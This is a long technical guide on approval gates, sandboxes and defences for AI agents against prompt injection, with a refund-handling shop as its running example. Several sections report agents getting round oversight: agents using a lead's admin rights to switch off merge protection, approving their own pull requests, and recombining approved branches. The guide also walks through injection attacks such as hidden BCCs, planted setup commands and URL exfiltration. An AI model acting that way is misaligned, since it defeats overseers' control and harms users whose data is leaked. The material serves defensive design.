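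*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes two runs that show the difference. In the first, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a release announcement on LinkedIn, and the call timed out. The model sensibly checked the recent posts before publishing again, but the original request was still in transit and took effect at the 90-second mark, leaving two posts. In the second, on Mastodon, the same model included an idempotency key in its request, retried after a timeout, and produced exactly one post. The agent reported the task as completed in both runs.

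The key has to stay the same across retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent, the type of action, its content and a time interval. A retry in the next interval would get a new key and could repeat the payment, while two separate refunds with the same content in one interval would merge into one. Guarded Commits computes the key from the approval record, so one approval always gives one key, however long the retries take.

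If the provider doesn't accept keys, it is best to check whether the action succeeded before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls* notes that this still leaves a small window in which duplicates can occur, and the LinkedIn post was duplicated in a similar window.

*Beyond Approved Actions* marks the approval as used before issuing the refund. This is safer for the shop's money because a crash between the two steps can't lead to a second payment. However, the refund may not be paid at all, and then someone has to find out what happened and approve it again.

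The reverse failure can also happen, where the provider pays but the ledger never records it. In Guarded Commits, the workflow then finds no completed action and either blocks further actions on the same order or requests a fresh review. A fresh review risks a second refund, because a new approval produces a new key, which the provider will treat as a new request. The current state on the reviewer's screen should therefore come from the payment provider, since the ledger is missing an entry.

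### What the reviewer should see

European payment law addresses a similar problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that confirms an online payment must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, and the provider may accept each code only once. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the named payees. The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules, but The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* reports that most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

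Gervais applies the precedent to agents in *What proof of human presence must mean*. The approval screen should take its critical details from the same structured description of the action that the executing service will enforce. The agent may explain its recommendation, but its explanation can't replace those details.

Kodathala and colleagues compared reviews based on an agent's description of its action with reviews based on a card built from the call itself. The reviewers were 15 language models. In one attack, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to another address. Its description of the email is accurate except for the copy. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card, which had both addresses in its title. Across all the attacks in the test, the models caught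 30% with the description and 98% with the card.

The cards also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none with the descriptions. Most of those refusals occurred because the test materials used strings such as "report placeholder" in place of real text, and the models objected to sending a placeholder.

The card follows six rules:

- It displays values with their type and in quotation marks, so that two different calls never look the same.
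- It makes invisible characters visible and flags long values, which could otherwise push the harmful part off the screen.
- It keeps argument names that the agent chose apart from the card's own labels.
- It names every recipient, account, web address and file path as a target.
- It flags any program code inside a command.
- It folds away the agent's explanation and labels it as untrusted.

Even a labelled explanation can do harm. One simulated reviewer believed the agent's text whenever it was on the screen, and attacks succeeded 54% of the time whether it saw the full card or only the agent's description. Removing the explanation from the card lowered this to 5%. The explanation didn't affect the 15 language models. Another simulated reviewer let through 6% of attacks with the full card, but 20% when it saw only the amount and payee, as in the payment rules, because the screen didn't show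 an email's extra recipient or altered text.

Tsipursky would also show the affected records and the consequences of going ahead, and give the reviewer a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone else. OWASP adds that the server should generate the details shown to the reviewer, since a compromised device could alter them. A passkey signature doesn't remove this risk, because the passkey signs the request without displaying it and the person still relies on the page to show what they are signing.

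An accurate approval card can still leave out a problem that arose in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and nothing is wrong with the tool, the recipient or the file name.

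They propose a screen that quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, states in one place what the action and the earlier steps add up to, and links that statement to the recorded events. To test it, they gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
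| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contain the same facts, and the gap between them is uncertain. After adjustment it is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People decided about five seconds faster with the stated consequence than with the log. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each screen.

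## Work done before review: sandboxes, drafts and pull requests

Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to make its refund software deduct the 10% restocking fee. The agent has to run the tests after each edit to learn whether the change works, and ending the run or pausing for approval every time would be impractical.

The usual solution is to let the agent write freely in an environment where its writes affect nothing else, and to have someone review the result when the result leaves that environment. The harness has to keep the writes contained.

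### Sandboxes with limited folders and no network

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The sandbox mode sets what the agent's commands can do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must ask for approval. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them, run commands or use the network. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands in the project folder and the temporary directories. By default, it still has to ask before editing anything elsewhere or using the network. A third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the sandbox. OpenAI's own configuration, shown in *Running Codex safely*, permits only the first two.

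The operating system enforces these limits on every program that a command starts, including test runners and package managers. This avoids much of the difficulty of judging a shell command by its text, because a Python script in the sandbox can't write outside the permitted folders or open a connection, whatever code the model puts in it.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from being asked to approve many requests, as a reason for the design. The user approves a boundary once instead of approving each command within it. For the restocking fee, the agent could make all its edits and run all its tests without a prompt, and would have to ask only to download a new package. Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a post by a consultancy, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. That figure doesn't show whether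 people judge the remaining prompts any better.

Some folders inside the project stay read-only, including `.git` and `.codex`. Git can run scripts stored in `.git`, so an agent that could write there might plant one that later runs outside the sandbox. When it starts, Codex recommends workspace-write mode for a folder under version control, where changes are easier to reverse, and read-only mode for any other.

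A sandbox needs both file and network limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out the user's SSH keys. Without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The cloud version of Codex starts with a setup phase that can use the network and any configured secrets to install what the project requires. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

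As in Codex, the sandbox may not cover every tool. When Claude Code sandboxes only its shell tool, its file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic also describes setups that sandbox the whole program. Any sandbox with a writable project folder lets the agent change the project's code, as intended. If the new refund code is wrong, it does no harm until the shop starts using it, so the review has to happen before then.

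### Drafts and pull requests

The support agent could have a `save_draft` tool that puts a reply to the customer in the shop's mailbox, where a person reads it and presses Send. The agent can rewrite the draft repeatedly, because the customer sees only the version that is sent. This protects the shop only if the agent's mail credentials allow it to save drafts but not send mail.

Pull requests let programmers review changes to code before accepting them. A pull request proposes to merge one branch, a separate line of changes, into another, usually the main version of the code. The hosting service shows every changed line, can run the tests, and collects comments. The main version changes only when someone merges the request. OpenAI advises users to treat Codex's output like any other pull request, reviewing the changes and running targeted checks.

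How well a pull request holds work back depends on the rules for merging. Adam Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London fintech startup, directed many Claude Code sessions that used his GitHub account. The company required passing tests and an approval from an account other than the author's before a merge. Manji (2026) reports in *Who Approved This?* that all 263 merges into the main branch between 3 and 16 October, excluding those by an automated updater, met this rule. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through his account. Neither GitHub's records nor the agents' logs can show whether he or the agent made the decision to approve.

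Before that period, agents had also used the account's administrator rights to turn the rule off for individual merges. The agents could bypass the rule because they held the credential it relied on. This is one company's report about itself, but the cause is general. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, counting only people's approvals, and letting only people change the protection settings.

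In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that in public GitHub projects, the share of agent-written pull requests merged with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written code, about 14%, by early 2026. However, 40.1% of the agents' requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Which group looks better reviewed depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

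### Safe outputs in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which keep write credentials away from the agent, apply fixed checks to its output before anyone reviews it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. The agent calls a tool such as `create_issue`. A gateway with no access to GitHub's write functions checks the arguments against a schema, appends the request to a file and returns "success" to the agent.
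2. After the agent has finished, a separate job with write permission downloads the file.
3. That job enforces a limit on the number of requests, cleans the text, removes links to unapproved sites if the developer has listed approved ones, and checks that the target repository is allowed.
4. The job resolves references between requests and then calls GitHub. A request that fails an earlier check never gets this far.

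Unlike `propose_refund`, these calls don't end the loop. The agent can request a new issue, continue reading and then request a comment on it. Since the issue doesn't exist yet, the agent gives it a temporary ID, which the later job replaces with the real number. The temporary ID serves the same purpose as writing "the credit from step 1" in a proposal. The disadvantage is that the model receives "success" for something that hasn't happened and that the later job may reject.

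The specification also requires output types such as `noop` and `report_incomplete`, which serve the same purpose as the shop's `no_action` and `hand_to_person`.

For code, the request produces a pull request. The shop could configure it like this:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    draft: true              # the agent can't override this
    max: 1                   # pull requests per run
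    allowed-files:
      - src/refunds/**       # refuse changes anywhere else
```

According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the default settings also block changes to files that declare the project's dependencies, to the agent's own instruction files and to repository security settings. A developer can have such changes turned into an issue for a person to handle instead. The agent's pull requests don't trigger the project's automated tests by default, so a reviewer may have no test results unless the developer turns the tests on.

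These checks cover only the form, number and destination of the changes, so the pull request would pass them all even if the agent calculated the fee as 10% of the wrong amount in `src/refunds`. GitHub acknowledges the remaining risk that an agent can stay within its limits and still produce content that seems legitimate but is wrong for the situation. Developers can preview the results in a staged mode without creating anything, which helps when they set up a workflow, but the person who merges still has to catch the mistake.

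### Working on a copy and adopting the result

A pull request delivers files. For other kinds of work, the harness can copy the environment the agent acts on, let it act there, and adopt the copy's state if the reviewer accepts. *LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a copy to make agents faster. A small model proposes the next few actions, and the harness runs any tools they call in the copy. A larger model then works out what it would have done at each point. The harness keeps the proposals up to the first mismatch and adopts the copy's state at that point, without running the tools again.

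When a small model of 0.6 billion parameters proposed actions to a larger model, whole tasks ran 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast as with the larger model alone. On the benchmarks that ran tools, the number of successful tasks changed by at most three in each of 16 comparisons, and it rose more often than it fell. The larger model accepts only actions identical to its own, so this method is no safer than letting the larger model act directly.

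Adopting the state without a rerun would still be useful for human approval, because the person could approve a result that already exists in the copy and the harness could adopt exactly that result. When the harness runs a call only after approval, the outcome can differ from what the person expected, even if a hash proves that the call is the same.

The method requires a copy of everything the action reads or changes. The shop can copy its order database but not its payment provider. If a new order also arrived while the agent was working, replacing the original database with the copy would erase that order, so the harness would have to apply only the agent's changes and check them for conflicts.

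A copy may also behave differently from the original. An agent that works offline without secrets can't test code that needs a live service or a password, and the shop's test data may contain no orders with unusual fees. Even repeated runs of the same test can give different results. An engineer at Manji's company found that a test in an agent-built pull request had passed in the automated checks but failed three of five runs on the engineer's own machine.

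### Cordon: one decision for the whole task

A sandbox can contain each command and still miss a problem that arises from several steps together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage by reading logs that contain an API key. It summarises the logs, writes a note on the fix and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message.

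Cordon groups the effects of a task into one transaction. In a database, a transaction is a set of changes that take effect together or not at all. Cordon's version also records how the agent arrived at each change:

| Field | Contents | In the outage example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The task whose effects belong together | Diagnose the outage and tell the team |
| Intents | The operations the agent requested | Read, summarise, write, send |
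| R | Data it read | The log files |
| O | Results that tools returned or the agent derived | The log text and the summary |
| G | Links showing what came from what | Log → summary → message |
| W, D | Recoverable writes and deletions | The new note |
| E | External effects waiting for release | The Slack message |
| A | The agent's authority and any approvals it needs | Permission to post in that channel |
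| Status | The stage of the transaction | Active, validating, committed, aborted or compensated |

Cordon intercepts each of the agent's tool calls. It puts local changes in a shadow state, a separate view of the files that the agent can read, so the agent can edit a file and then test the edited version. To run a command, Cordon makes a temporary copy of the project, applies the pending changes, and executes the command in a sandbox with the network blocked by default. It holds messages and other external actions in an outbox.

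The commit boundary, the point after which Cordon can no longer simply discard the work, comes after it has checked the whole transaction. In simplified notation, the rule is:

```
commit(T) only if valid(T, C) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D)
C = (the user's current intent, the agent's authority, the policy)
```

Cordon copies the changes into the real project and releases the messages only if the transaction T satisfies the current constraints C, every external effect is still in the outbox, and Cordon can restore every local file. Otherwise, it discards the changes and the messages. In the example, the links from the log to the Slack message show that the message derives from a secret, even if the summary no longer contains the key in its original form. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule, in which a task's effects become final only if its required conditions hold.

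Like a proposal that ends the loop, a held call has no result, so the agent in the headphones exchange still couldn't get its credit code before the commit.

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows covering five kinds of harm, including writes to sensitive files, leaked secrets and mass deletions. They connected Cordon to a commercial agent runtime using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45 workflows. Cordon stopped all 45, while simpler defences, such as rules for each tool, a sandbox alone or filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 in time, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

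In one case, a cleanup command tried to delete many files inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox would permit this, but Cordon discarded the pending deletions because together they exceeded its limit.

The 45 out of 45 result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers wrote the workflows around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for and used the same rules to define a violation. They also built the simpler defences themselves, as imitations of existing approaches, so the results don't show how the commercial products would have performed.

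Tasks took 25.55 seconds on average without Cordon. With Cordon, including the wait for approval, they took 31.35 seconds when the experiment approved every request and 23.64 seconds when it rejected them. Excluding that wait, Cordon was about 25–28% faster than the unprotected agent, mainly because it cut off long harmful runs. The timing experiment didn't include ordinary tasks, which offer no such saving. On samples from two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% in both cases on the other, so Cordon didn't noticeably reduce its performance on these tasks.

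The rollback test is more informative for anyone who relies on version control to undo an agent's work. Chen and colleagues replayed five scripted failures three times each, rolled back the bad step and checked whether the task could continue:

| Method | Rollback alone | Failed step, rollback and check | Leftover differences | Able to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
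| `git restore` | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` and `git clean` | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Times and leftover differences are medians. Git's basic commands leave new, untracked files behind. Adding `git clean` removes them, but it couldn't repair a change the agent had made to a file's permissions. Cordon was slower overall because it records the state before each step, though a tenth of a second is unlikely to bother users.

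Cordon protects only the operations that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. To save time, its snapshots leave out `.git` and `node_modules`, the folder where JavaScript projects keep installed packages. A test that depends on those packages could fail in Cordon's copy but pass in the real project.

### Undoing a change that has already happened

Another approach is to make the real change and keep a way to reverse it. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a tutorial, an agent can search a collection of documents freely but needs approval to add one. The `saveDocument` tool comes with a second function, `revert`:

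```js
saveDocument: {
  requiresApproval: true,
  execute: async (input) => { /* upload, then return the new id */ },
  revert: async (_input, result) => { /* delete the document with that id */ }
}
```

Cloudflare's runtime records each call and its result, so it can later pass the right ID to `revert`. Undo complements approval because a person may approve a document and discover a mistake in it a week later. But deleting the document doesn't undo its effects. A document becomes searchable within seconds of being saved, so another agent may have quoted it to customers before someone reverts it. For a tool that overwrites documents, `revert` would also need a stored copy of the old version.

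Many actions have no such reversal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that payments and sent messages often can't be undone because the agent doesn't own them. The only option left is compensation, a new action that makes up for the old one. The shop can ask a customer to return an excess refund, but she may refuse. It's possible to replace a leaked API key but not a leaked home address. Only 27 of the 435 works that the survey examined offered any rollback mechanism.

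Harnesses can decide which tool calls to check based on whether the action is reversible. *MemTX* (2026) lets reversible tools run without a check but checks every irreversible call. In its example, the harness blocks a refund while the agent has only tentatively concluded that the customer is eligible.

### One large review at the end

If an agent works for hours before review, the reviewer gets all of its work at once. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file reduced the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. If that effect compounds, ten more files cut the odds by about 60%.

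A file without comments may be fine, so the researchers also looked at which files later needed a bug fix. Files needed fixes least often in pull requests of around ten files, and more often in both very small and very large ones. This is a correlation, but it doesn't support splitting work into the smallest possible pieces. Perhaps reviewers of very small pull requests lack the context to judge them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that when unrelated changes are mixed together, reviewers may miss a critical change among irrelevant ones.

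Agents can also recombine work that was sensibly split up for review. At Manji's company, agents had split a redesign into eight pull requests, each building on the one below, and an engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven downwards in 58 seconds, using branches that the approval rule didn't cover. This changed the contents of the bottom request, so GitHub cancelled its approval. About half an hour later, the engineer approved the combined change, which was 1,325 lines across 56 files. The approval rule worked as designed, but it's impossible to tell from the records how closely anyone read the whole change.

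Reviewers can also overestimate the quality of finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The researchers had told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality. When the faulty code passed those checks, participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

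## What an agent can do without approval

By the time a reviewer sees a refund proposal, a pull request or a request to leave the sandbox, the agent has usually made several calls that nobody looked at. How much the review protects depends on what those calls could do, separately and in combination. The developer can work this out from the design alone, before the agent runs.

### Three lists and a question

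The developer starts with three lists:

1. The tools that run without approval. Each entry should cover what the tool could do with the worst arguments a model might give it. The label isn't enough, because its author may have got it wrong.
2. The credentials the agent process holds, including any key in a file that one of those tools can read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The list should therefore include everything the key permits, whatever the developer meant it for.
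3. The addresses the process can reach, including any that a redirect could lead to.

Whether these calls are safe without approval depends on what an attacker could do with any sequence of them. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. In its example, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant picks a project and reads its description, where an attacker has planted an instruction for AI systems to download and run a program. Reading the page changes nothing, and running setup commands is part of the job, but together they let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

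For a small agent, a few lines of code can search for such chains. Each entry in `FREE` is something an unapproved call can do, with what it needs on the left and what it yields on the right:

```python
FREE = [
    (set(),                      {"ticket text"}),         # read_ticket
    (set(),                      {"customer orders"}),     # search_orders
    ({"any web address"},        {"web pages"}),           # fetch_url
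    ({"any web address",
      "customer orders"},        {"orders on an outside server"}),
]

def reach(has):
    while True:
        gained = {g for needs, gives in FREE if needs <= has for g in gives}
        if gained <= has:
            return has                 # nothing new, so this is the answer
        has = has | gained
```

The last entry is also `fetch_url`, with order details written into the address. On its first pass, `reach({"any web address"})` finds that the agent can get the ticket, the orders and web pages. On the second, it combines the orders with an open address, so the orders can end up on someone else's server. The third pass adds nothing, so the search stops.

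Nobody can list everything a shell can do, so a list of what an agent can do without approval will be incomplete if the agent has a shell. The developer then has to rely on the lists of credentials and addresses, and assume that any command can use everything on them.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define a privilege escalation as any action outside T_q, the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request q. They acknowledge that usually nobody knows T_q in advance. A developer can still limit the damage an escalation can do by reducing what the agent can reach.

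### The support agent in four designs

Anyone can write to the shop's support address, so `read_ticket` may return text from an attacker. Suppose also that `search_orders` can return every customer's orders, with names and addresses.

| Design | Runs without approval | Payment key | Web addresses | Worst result without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free tools | All three reading tools and `issue_refund` | In the agent process | Any | Wrong refunds paid, customer data sent out |
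| Gated refunds | The reading tools | In the agent process | Any | Customer data sent out |
| Proposals | The reading tools and the exits | Elsewhere | Any | Customer data sent out, false proposals made |
| Proposals with known sites | The same | Elsewhere | `shop.example` only | False proposals made |

If the agent can call tools without approval, a ticket could contain instructions to refund every recent order the agent can find. The refund tool's checks would allow each refund the shop hasn't already made.

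Gating `issue_refund` stops that if the gate works and nothing else in the process can use the payment key. In the two proposal designs, credential confinement keeps the key out of the process.

The first three rows have the same three reading tools, so the same leak is possible in each. An attacker submits a ticket asking the agent to look up recent orders and then open a page on the attacker's site, with the customers' names and addresses in the URL. Neither call changes anything in the shop, and the data leaves with the request, before the agent proposes anything. A reviewer might then see a correct refund of €108 and approve it.

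Limiting `fetch_url` to `shop.example` closes this route. The agent could still put a customer's address in a URL, but the request would go to the shop's own server. The harness still has to check every redirect, and the permitted site must not have a page where outsiders can read what the agent sends, such as a public comment form that accepts text in the URL.

The list of permitted sites must be chosen carefully. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes several products that leaked data despite having such a list. One list included a service where attackers could collect data through their own account. Another included a domain whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy it.

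Anthropic used a narrower rule for the fetch tool in its Claude chat product. The tool could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher had used those links to extract a user's name, city and employer, which the agent revealed by its choice of links to follow. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

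Displaying content to a reviewer can also leak data. In May 2026, Willison reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened one, loading its images could send data to an outside server. The shop's `reason` field could leak data the same way if the review page displays formatted text, so the page should show the reason and the quotes as plain text and load nothing from them.

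The harness could also stop the leak by restricting `search_orders` to the account of the customer who wrote the ticket, as long as the shop has verified who that is. Or it could fetch the policy page at the start and disable `fetch_url` before the agent reads any tickets or orders. Every tool stays read-only in both cases.

### False proposals

Restricting the addresses doesn't stop prompt injection. A hostile ticket can still influence everything the agent does next, but it can affect the shop's money only by getting the agent to request a refund.

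Suppose the ticket for the €120 headphones contains a line, invisible in the shop's inbox, stating that staff have agreed to waive the restocking fee. The agent proposes a €120 refund and quotes that line as evidence. The order exists, the amount doesn't exceed the price, and the quote matches text that a tool returned, so every automatic check passes and only the reviewer can still stop the refund. If the reviewer is a model, the planted text may influence it too.

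The harness can help the reviewer by showing where each quote came from. A reviewer has less reason to trust "Staff agreed to waive the fee" under the heading "written by the customer" than under "shop policy". The proposal's fields also limit what an attacker can do. `RefundProposal` has no destination field, so the payment software can refund only the original card. An attacker could get a larger refund on their own order, but couldn't divert someone else's refund to another account.

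A false proposal can come from an instruction the agent read while handling an earlier ticket. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, points out that if an agent keeps its context across several tasks, a planted instruction could tell it to wait for a task that provides the tools the attack needs. Starting each ticket in a new run with an empty context prevents this.

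The reviewer also doesn't see cases where the agent calls `no_action`, which closes a ticket without moving money and so needs no approval. The agent can therefore harm a genuine customer by wrongly refusing them. To catch these mistakes, the shop would have to check a sample of the cases or give customers a way to appeal.

### Three design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. These side effects include data leaks, even through a link in the agent's answer. The shop's proposal design meets this principle for payments, because a person has to act before any money moves, but it won't meet it for data until `fetch_url` is restricted.

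**Action-selector.** The model turns a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and never sees their results. In code, this is the agent loop without the line that appends the result to the conversation:

```python
def select(request):
    reply = model([request], ACTIONS)
    return execute(reply.tool_calls[0])    # the model never sees the result
```

With no results to read, the model doesn't need another turn, so every tool is in effect terminal. A customer service bot of this kind could link to the customer's last order or send them to the password change page. Text in the order record can't influence the bot because it never reads the record. The customer's message can still lead it to choose the wrong action, but only one on the list. The pattern can't handle the headphones case, because the model has to read the order and the policy to work out the €108.

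In **plan-then-execute**, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the harness then runs that list. Results can fill in later arguments but can't add a call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. It plans one call to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call, but it can change the text of the email.

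*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the same gap and recommends approval for critical or irreversible steps. It also advises giving the agent only the tool required for the current step, so that an agent adding up costs can't send email.

A plan for the shop could fix the address of the policy page in advance, which would prevent the leak through `fetch_url`. But the agent has to read the ticket to know whether to propose a refund, a replacement or nothing, so the plan would have to allow for all three, and the ticket would still influence the choice.

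In the dual LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code passes results between them, either as values in a strict format or as named variables whose contents the privileged model can't see. If the user wants to email someone whose address is in a document, the quarantined model finds the address and the code stores it as `$VAR`. The privileged model outputs a call that sends the message to `$VAR`, and the code inserts the real address when it runs the call.

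In the shop, the quarantined model could read the ticket and return an order number, made up only of digits, and one of a few fixed reasons for the refund. These limits would block an instruction hidden in the ticket but not a false claim, because "arrived broken" is a valid reason whether or not it is true. *AgentDojo* gives a similar example, in which text in a hotel's listing leads the model that reads it to recommend that hotel. Separating the models cannot prevent this, because the attacker just needs the model to answer the user's question wrongly.

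### When an agent needs review

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives one test to help decide whether an agent needs a person, or some other reliable check, before it acts. It lists three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can use an agent that has all three to steal the data. Any tool that can make a web request can send information out, including one that loads an image or gives the user a link to click. Willison considers removing one of the capabilities the only reliable defence, and the ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove.

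OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode in June 2026. According to Willison, it uses fixed rules to limit outgoing requests. It doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model or making its answers less accurate.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to actions. It allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input;
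- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without approval from a person or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability. For example, an agent that could delete customer records but couldn't contact the outside world would pass Willison's test but fail Meta's.

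The support agent fails both tests in the first three designs because it reads tickets from strangers, can search customer records, and can communicate externally through `fetch_url`, even though that tool is read-only. Requiring approval for refunds doesn't change that. When `fetch_url` is limited to known sites, the agent passes because it can't send data to arbitrary sites and can't move the shop's money without a person's approval.

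Meta describes a travel assistant that reads the open web and has access to the user's private information, so a person confirms every booking or payment. The assistant may open only URLs from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. Meta also allows an agent's capabilities to change during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web first, then lose all outside communication before it gains access to internal systems.

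Passing both tests doesn't remove the need for human review, because the tests only concern attackers. An agent that read only trusted tickets would satisfy the Rule of Two but could still miss the restocking fee and pay €120 instead of €108. Meta notes that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

### Measured effects on attacks and tasks

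The first widely used measurements come from *AgentDojo*, which tests an agent in simulated email, chat, banking and travel systems. It has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases that pair a task with an attack planted in the data. Researchers report how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. They also report the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, did what the attacker wanted in 47.7% of cases when the planted message correctly named the user and the model.

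A defence called the tool filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. Before reading any untrusted data, the model picks the tools that the task requires, and the harness turns off the rest. This worked well because many user tasks needed only read tools, while the attacks needed write tools. The result is good early evidence for keeping write tools away from an agent that doesn't need them.

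In 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The shop's agent is such a case, since its job is to arrange refunds and the attacker wants a refund. A filter can't help there, so the shop needs a proposal or a gate.

A stronger defence from 2025, CaMeL, has the model write a program for the task and tracks where each piece of data came from while the program runs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with nine other defences on five models. Another model rewrote each planted message over six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions had succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

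Some of the other defences did much worse against rewritten messages than against fixed attacks. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten messages succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Ma and colleagues found that defences that limit what the agent can do generally held up better than filters. They also found that defences that track where data comes from don't depend on the attacker's wording, as long as their policies are right.

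The results also depended on how much the user left to the agent. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user's request left the choice of action entirely to something the agent would read, such as a to-do list. For two more precise types of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. "Deal with this ticket" is about as open as a request can be, so the shop's agent is in the most exposed group. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three of the systems that restrict actions, kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request. For many of the open requests, Progent and DRIFT gave the agent only read-only tools.

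These models are small or old by current standards, so the comparison between defences matters more than the rates themselves. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 0.3% of the fixed attacks, so a low rate against fixed attacks may be due to the model rather than the defence.

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a system that controls how information moves between tools. It labels each tool with security attributes, tracks information flow during a run, and lets an operator forbid particular paths or require approval for them. For the shop, a rule could require approval for any `fetch_url` call to an outside address after `search_orders` has run. SEAgent stopped every attack in their tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, though they measured security and task completion on different benchmarks. The system assumes that the tools come from a trusted source.

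The newest results, from October 2026, suggest that strong protection needn't cost many completed tasks. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, trained a small controller that sits between the model and the tools and distinguishes what the user authorised from what the agent has read. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B and the invoice asks for the money to go to account C, the amount may come from the invoice but the recipient may not. In the AgentDojo test, the controller compares two complete attempts at the task and chooses one. The agent was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model:

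| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVISO | 0.28% | 85.41% | 87.63% |
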